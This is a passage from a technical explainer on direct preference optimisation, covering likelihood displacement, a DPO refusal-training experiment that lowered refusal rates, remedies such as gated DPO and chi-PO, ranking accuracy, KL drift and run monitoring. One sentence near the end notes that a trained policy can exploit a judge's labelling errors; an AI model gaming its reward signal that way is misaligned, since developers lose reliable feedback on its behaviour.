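In the last row, the chosen and rejected answers are opposites. The chosen token lost nearly all its probability, but the displacement was benign because the probability went to other spellings of the same word. When the two answers were close in meaning, much of the probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The results were similar with IPO and with models that had not gone through the fine-tuning stage. Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the fine-tuning stage, but these experiments show that it does not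 require any of them.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from the hidden representations at each token position. Let $S_w$ be the sum of these representations over the chosen response, and $S_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) of the pair is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

Their theory predicts that the chosen response's log-probability falls further when the pair's CHES score is higher. To test this, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely, and training on the highest-scoring pairs made them much less likely. Neither the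 edit distance between the responses, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as a predictor, nor the similarity of their final hidden representations predicted the fall.

In the subsets with low scores, where the pairs are sufficiently distinct, the likelihood of the chosen responses rises. This contradicts the conclusion, which *MaPPO* (2025) attributes to Rafailov and colleagues, that DPO inevitably lowers that likelihood because the expected log-ratio is tied to a KL divergence. As shown earlier, the log-ratio does have to fall on average over samples from the reference model, but the chosen responses are a selected group and need not follow that average.

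Response length also affects the CHES score. In pairs with a high score, the rejected response is often the longer one. Hidden representations in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to increase the score's first term. Razin and colleagues therefore use a length-normalised version of the score to filter data.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

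The clearest evidence of harm comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and sampled two answers from each model to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. The researchers ran DPO on these pairs. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Held-out prompts showed similar drops.

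For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO therefore mostly trained the model to prefer one refusal over another, much as in the "No" and "Never" experiment. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

The rejected answers were the model's own samples, so they were not especially unlikely under the policy. Sampling from the starting model, which Ren and Sutherland's analysis favours, is therefore not enough to prevent displacement if the two responses are too similar. Human-labelled responses from various other models caused no displacement here.

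Razin and colleagues tested two remedies. One adds a likelihood term for the chosen response to the DPO loss, so the policies in the opening table no longer have the same loss. This term is much like the cross-entropy term in the original SLiC loss, and Pal and colleagues proposed a method of the same kind, DPO-Positive, in 2024. The other remedy keeps only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Both prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the drop returned.

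Filtering needs only one pass of the model over the dataset, but discarding 85% of the pairs is a serious drawback when the model has to learn more than refusal from them. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models despite displacement, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting. A fall in the chosen likelihood is therefore a reason to read some samples before changing the loss.

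### Calibrating the reward or weakening the downward push

Another group of remedies changes how the loss treats the two log-ratios. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implicit reward towards a fixed target, so the loss depends on the log-ratios themselves as well as on their difference. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, instead reduce the weight of the rejected response once it is already unlikely. They multiply its log-ratio by a gate

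$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If the rejected response in the running example has 20 tokens, its log-probability of −50 gives $s = e^{-2.5} = 0.082$ and $g = 0.29$. Its log-ratio of −2 then counts as −0.58, and the logit is 0.36 instead of 0.5. Lowering the rejected response further now does little for the loss, so more of the remaining improvement has to come from raising the chosen one.

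Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M with 5,000 pairs from the Anthropic dialogues. The table shows the average changes in log-probability from the supervised model, including changes for responses unrelated to the pair.

| Method | Score difference | Chosen response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on both responses | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
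| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Under DPO, the model's most likely output gained 5.85 while the chosen, rejected and unrelated responses all fell, as expected from the squeezing effect. IPO and gated DPO ended with the same score difference but had very different effects on unrelated responses, so runs with an identical average $\rho$ can still move probability to different places.

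The second row shows the results of a remedy from *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which fine-tunes the model on both responses first so that the rejected one is no longer unlikely when DPO begins. The paper reports that other responses then lose probability more slowly. Mouiche and Bahi found this too, but the chosen response's probability fell as far as before, and the score difference was much smaller. DPO-Shift, which weakens the rejected term by the same schedule for every pair, helped little here.

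These results come from one small model, and the researchers who ran the comparison also designed the gate. DPO moved further than most other methods, so part of its larger fall may come from training past where they stopped. A fairer test would compare the methods at an equal score difference or KL divergence. However, Mouiche and Bahi found that the gate also raised the chosen likelihood in three other models, of up to 7 billion parameters.

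Removing the downward push altogether would probably be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds signs that it helps DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning, although its effect on win rates was ambiguous. In the SLiC-HF experiments, contrasting good summaries with bad ones helped far more than imitating the good ones. Calibration may also have a drawback. It gives each response its own target, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found that losses that do this performed worse on chat with an 8B model.

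### When the policy still ranks the pair wrongly

Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 12 higher than the chosen one. If training raises $\rho$ to 5, the policy still favours the rejected response by 7. The pair counts as correct under reward accuracy, and its IPO loss at $\tau = 0.1$ is zero, but it counts as wrong under ranking accuracy, which doesn't use the reference model.

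Ranking this pair correctly requires $\rho$ to exceed 12. At $\rho = 12$, the IPO loss is $(12-5)^2 = 49$, almost twice the 25 it was before training. The normalised hinge with $\beta = 0.1$ stops updating the pair at $\rho = 10$, when the policy still favours the rejected response by 2. DPO keeps increasing $\rho$, but its weight on the pair shrinks as $\rho$ grows.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, state the condition for DPO in terms of the loss. If the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on it is at most

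$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, this threshold is 0.263 for $c = 12$ and 0.007 for $c = 50$. Because the threshold differs from pair to pair, a low average loss does not show which pairs the policy ranks correctly.

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for a range of published models and found it below 60% on most common preference datasets. The next table gives their results on AlpacaFarm for models trained with DPO or RLHF. They also calculated the accuracy each model would have at the exact optimum of its training objective for a range of values of $\beta$, and the table shows the median.

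| Model | Accuracy, total log-probability | At the optimum | Accuracy, average per token | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points. Accuracies of 40% and 42% are worse than guessing, probably because people tend to choose the longer response, which usually has the lower total probability. Averaging over tokens removes most of this effect, but no one generates text from length-averaged probabilities, so the corrected figure is harder to interpret.

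Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic dialogues to see how DPO changes rankings during training. At the point of lowest validation loss, the Pythia run had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the gap on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only after the model had begun to overfit. Hard pairs tended to be long, and easy ones generally had clearer preferences.

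### Whether ranking is the right test

As shown earlier, the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective can rank a pair wrongly. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference gap of 12 in favour of the rejected response, the optimal policy reverses the reference model's ranking only if more than $\sigma(1.2)$, or 77%, of judges prefer the chosen response. If only 70% prefer it, the optimal policy still favours the rejected response.

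The calculated optimum is also a demanding standard. The AlpacaFarm figures are close to 100% because, when $\beta$ is small, even a modest majority multiplies the odds by a huge factor. Few developers train that far, and the over-optimisation experiments in the previous section suggest that they shouldn't.

Chen and colleagues study ranking accuracy because many preference methods are meant to raise the probability of better responses relative to worse ones, and because a deployed model generates text from $\pi$ rather than from the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. They do not recommend it as a measure of quality. Ranking accuracy matters directly when a developer uses the policy's likelihoods to choose among candidate answers. When the model only writes answers, the order of two texts it would almost never produce matters much less.

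The relation between ranking accuracy and win rate changes during training. Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints from one epoch of DPO on Pythia 2.8B and had GPT-4 judge 500 responses from each. Early on, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the test loss was still decreasing. Ranking accuracy is therefore most informative alongside win rate, because a widening gap between the two is a sign of over-optimisation.

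Chen and colleagues suggest using a stronger reference model or fresh pairs from the current policy when an application needs correct rankings. They also tested a loss that multiplies the reference model's log-probability gap by a factor $\gamma$. A $\gamma$ below 1 makes wrong rankings easier to reverse, but it also weakens the constraint keeping the policy close to the reference model. The win rate followed ranking accuracy more closely when $\gamma$ was large.

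### Drift towards responses outside the data

As the derivation of DPO showed, a pairwise loss has no unique minimum when the dataset leaves out some possible responses. Azar and colleagues' example for IPO shows how far the policy can then drift. It has three actions, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, a uniform reference policy, and a sampling distribution that produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each and never produces $y_3$. If $y_1$ always beats $y_2$ and $\tau = 1$, any policy under which $y_1$ is $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as likely as $y_2$ minimises the loss. Up to rounding, (0.41, 0.25, 0.34) and (0.006, 0.004, 0.99) are both such policies. The first has a KL divergence of 0.02 from the reference policy, while the second has one of 1.04, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three actions.

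With a real dataset, training approaches one of these minimisers, and which one depends on how the network generalises. The loss on recorded pairs does not measure this generalisation.

### Penalties on recorded responses and on fresh samples

Tang and colleagues compare this offline penalty with the KL divergence. Near the reference model, as the expansion in the previous section showed, the pairwise loss penalises the average of $\rho^2$ over recorded pairs. The KL penalty has a similar form. With $a(y)$ again standing for a response's log-ratio, differentiating the KL divergence gives

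$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[a(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\nabla_\theta\, \tfrac{1}{2} a(y)^2\Big]$$

The first step uses the fact that $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. In the last expression, we hold the samples fixed while differentiating the square. For pairs of independent samples from the policy, the gradient of $\frac{1}{2}\rho^2$ averages to twice the KL gradient.

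Both penalties therefore discourage squared changes in log-probability, but the offline loss does so on responses generated by $\mu$ before training, while the KL penalty does so on responses generated by the current policy.

Tang and colleagues tracked the KL divergence and the offline penalty, which is half the average squared score difference, while training on the Reddit summaries. With a large $\beta$, the two quantities rose and fell together. With a small $\beta$, the offline penalty grew quickly and predicted the KL divergence poorly. In the range where the two were well correlated, the KL divergence went from about 0.3 to 32 and the offline penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2. Both grew by a factor of about 100, although Tang and colleagues describe the variation in the KL divergence as an order of magnitude more drastic, which is true of the absolute sizes. The six losses they compared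 behaved alike, with slightly larger swings in KL divergence for DPO.

These measurements are fairly reassuring for cautious training, because every run starts with both penalties at zero and a large $\beta$ keeps them linked. They also show that a developer has to measure the KL divergence separately once the policy has moved far from the reference model.

### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty itself is too weak when the data cover few of the possible responses. They measure how well the reference model covers a policy with the coefficient

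$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

which is large when the policy often produces responses that the reference model rarely would. Without a cautious penalty, the amount of data a method needs can depend on the worst-covered policy that training could reach. Their method, $\chi$PO, needs an amount that depends only on the coverage of the good policy it competes with.

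$\chi$PO adds a $\chi^2$ divergence to the KL penalty. The added term is half the average of $(u-1)^2$, where $u = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability ratio. Solving for the reward as in DPO then gives $\beta(u + \log u)$ plus a constant, in place of $\beta \log u$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and a response's reward is 1 higher than that of a response that keeps its reference probability, the KL penalty alone makes the better response about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model. The combined penalty makes it only about 9 times as likely.

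With this substitution, the loss also no longer depends on $\rho$ alone. For the policy in the running example, with log-ratios of +3 and −2, using $u + \log u$ reduces the DPO loss from 0.474 to 0.08. For the policy that lowered the probability of both responses, with log-ratios of −10 and −15, the loss stays at 0.474 because $u$ is almost zero. The new loss therefore favours policies that raise the chosen response's probability, but it does not directly penalise those that lower it.

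Huang and colleagues also prove that DPO with an added supervised loss on samples from the reference model does not have the same guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, an unrealistic assumption for language models. So although a likelihood term prevented a particular failure in the refusal experiments, it offers no general protection against errors on poorly covered responses.

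### What fresh samples change

If the current policy generates new responses during training and a judge labels them, the loss starts to cover the responses the policy has drifted towards. In the three-action example, a policy that picks $y_3$ 99% of the time has zero loss on the original data. If a new sample pairs $y_1$ with $y_3$ and the judge prefers $y_1$, the score difference is about −5.1 and the target is 0.5, so the IPO loss on that pair is about 31.

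Such pairs are rare when the policy has nearly collapsed. Only about 2% of pairs sampled from this policy would contain two different actions, and a pair of identical responses provides no training signal. It is better to refresh the data before the policy has moved far, or to mix in samples from the reference model, as Calandriello and colleagues' IPO-MD does.

Fresh samples also reduce squeezing, since responses the policy generated recently are unlikely to have low probability under it. But the two responses in a pair may still not differ in a useful way, as the pairs of refusals showed. A developer who samples several answers per prompt can address both problems by pairing answers that differ clearly in quality and dropping prompts where all the answers are alike. Label errors still limit the result, because a policy can exploit a judge's errors on fresh samples as well as on fixed ones.

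### What to monitor during a run

The loss, margin and reward accuracy are all computed from $\rho$, so a developer also needs measurements that don't depend on it. A few hundred held-out prompts are enough for most of these. One fresh sample per prompt is enough to estimate the KL divergence, but the estimate is noisy for long responses, so the trend across checkpoints is more useful than any single value. The log-ratios of the dataset's chosen responses cannot replace this estimate, because they can average −10 while the policy's own samples have become far more likely than before.

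Tracking the log-probability of the starting model's most likely answer to each prompt also helps to detect squeezing. If it rises while the log-probabilities of the chosen, rejected and unrelated responses all fall, the policy is concentrating probability on answers that were already likely before preference training.

| Measure | Warning sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, logged separately | The chosen response falls while $\rho$ rises | Read samples; if they have got worse, remove pairs of near-identical responses or add a likelihood term |
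| KL divergence on fresh samples | It rises quickly while the loss on recorded pairs barely changes | Use an earlier checkpoint, a larger $\beta$ or fresh pairs |
| Length of fresh responses | It keeps growing, or more responses reach the generation limit | Look for repetition and compare the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in the data |
| Ranking accuracy, with total and per-token log-probabilities | It rises while the win rate falls | Stop, and return to the checkpoint with the best win rate |
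| Win rate against the starting model on held-out prompts | It falls across several checkpoints | Keep the best checkpoint, even if the loss is still going down |
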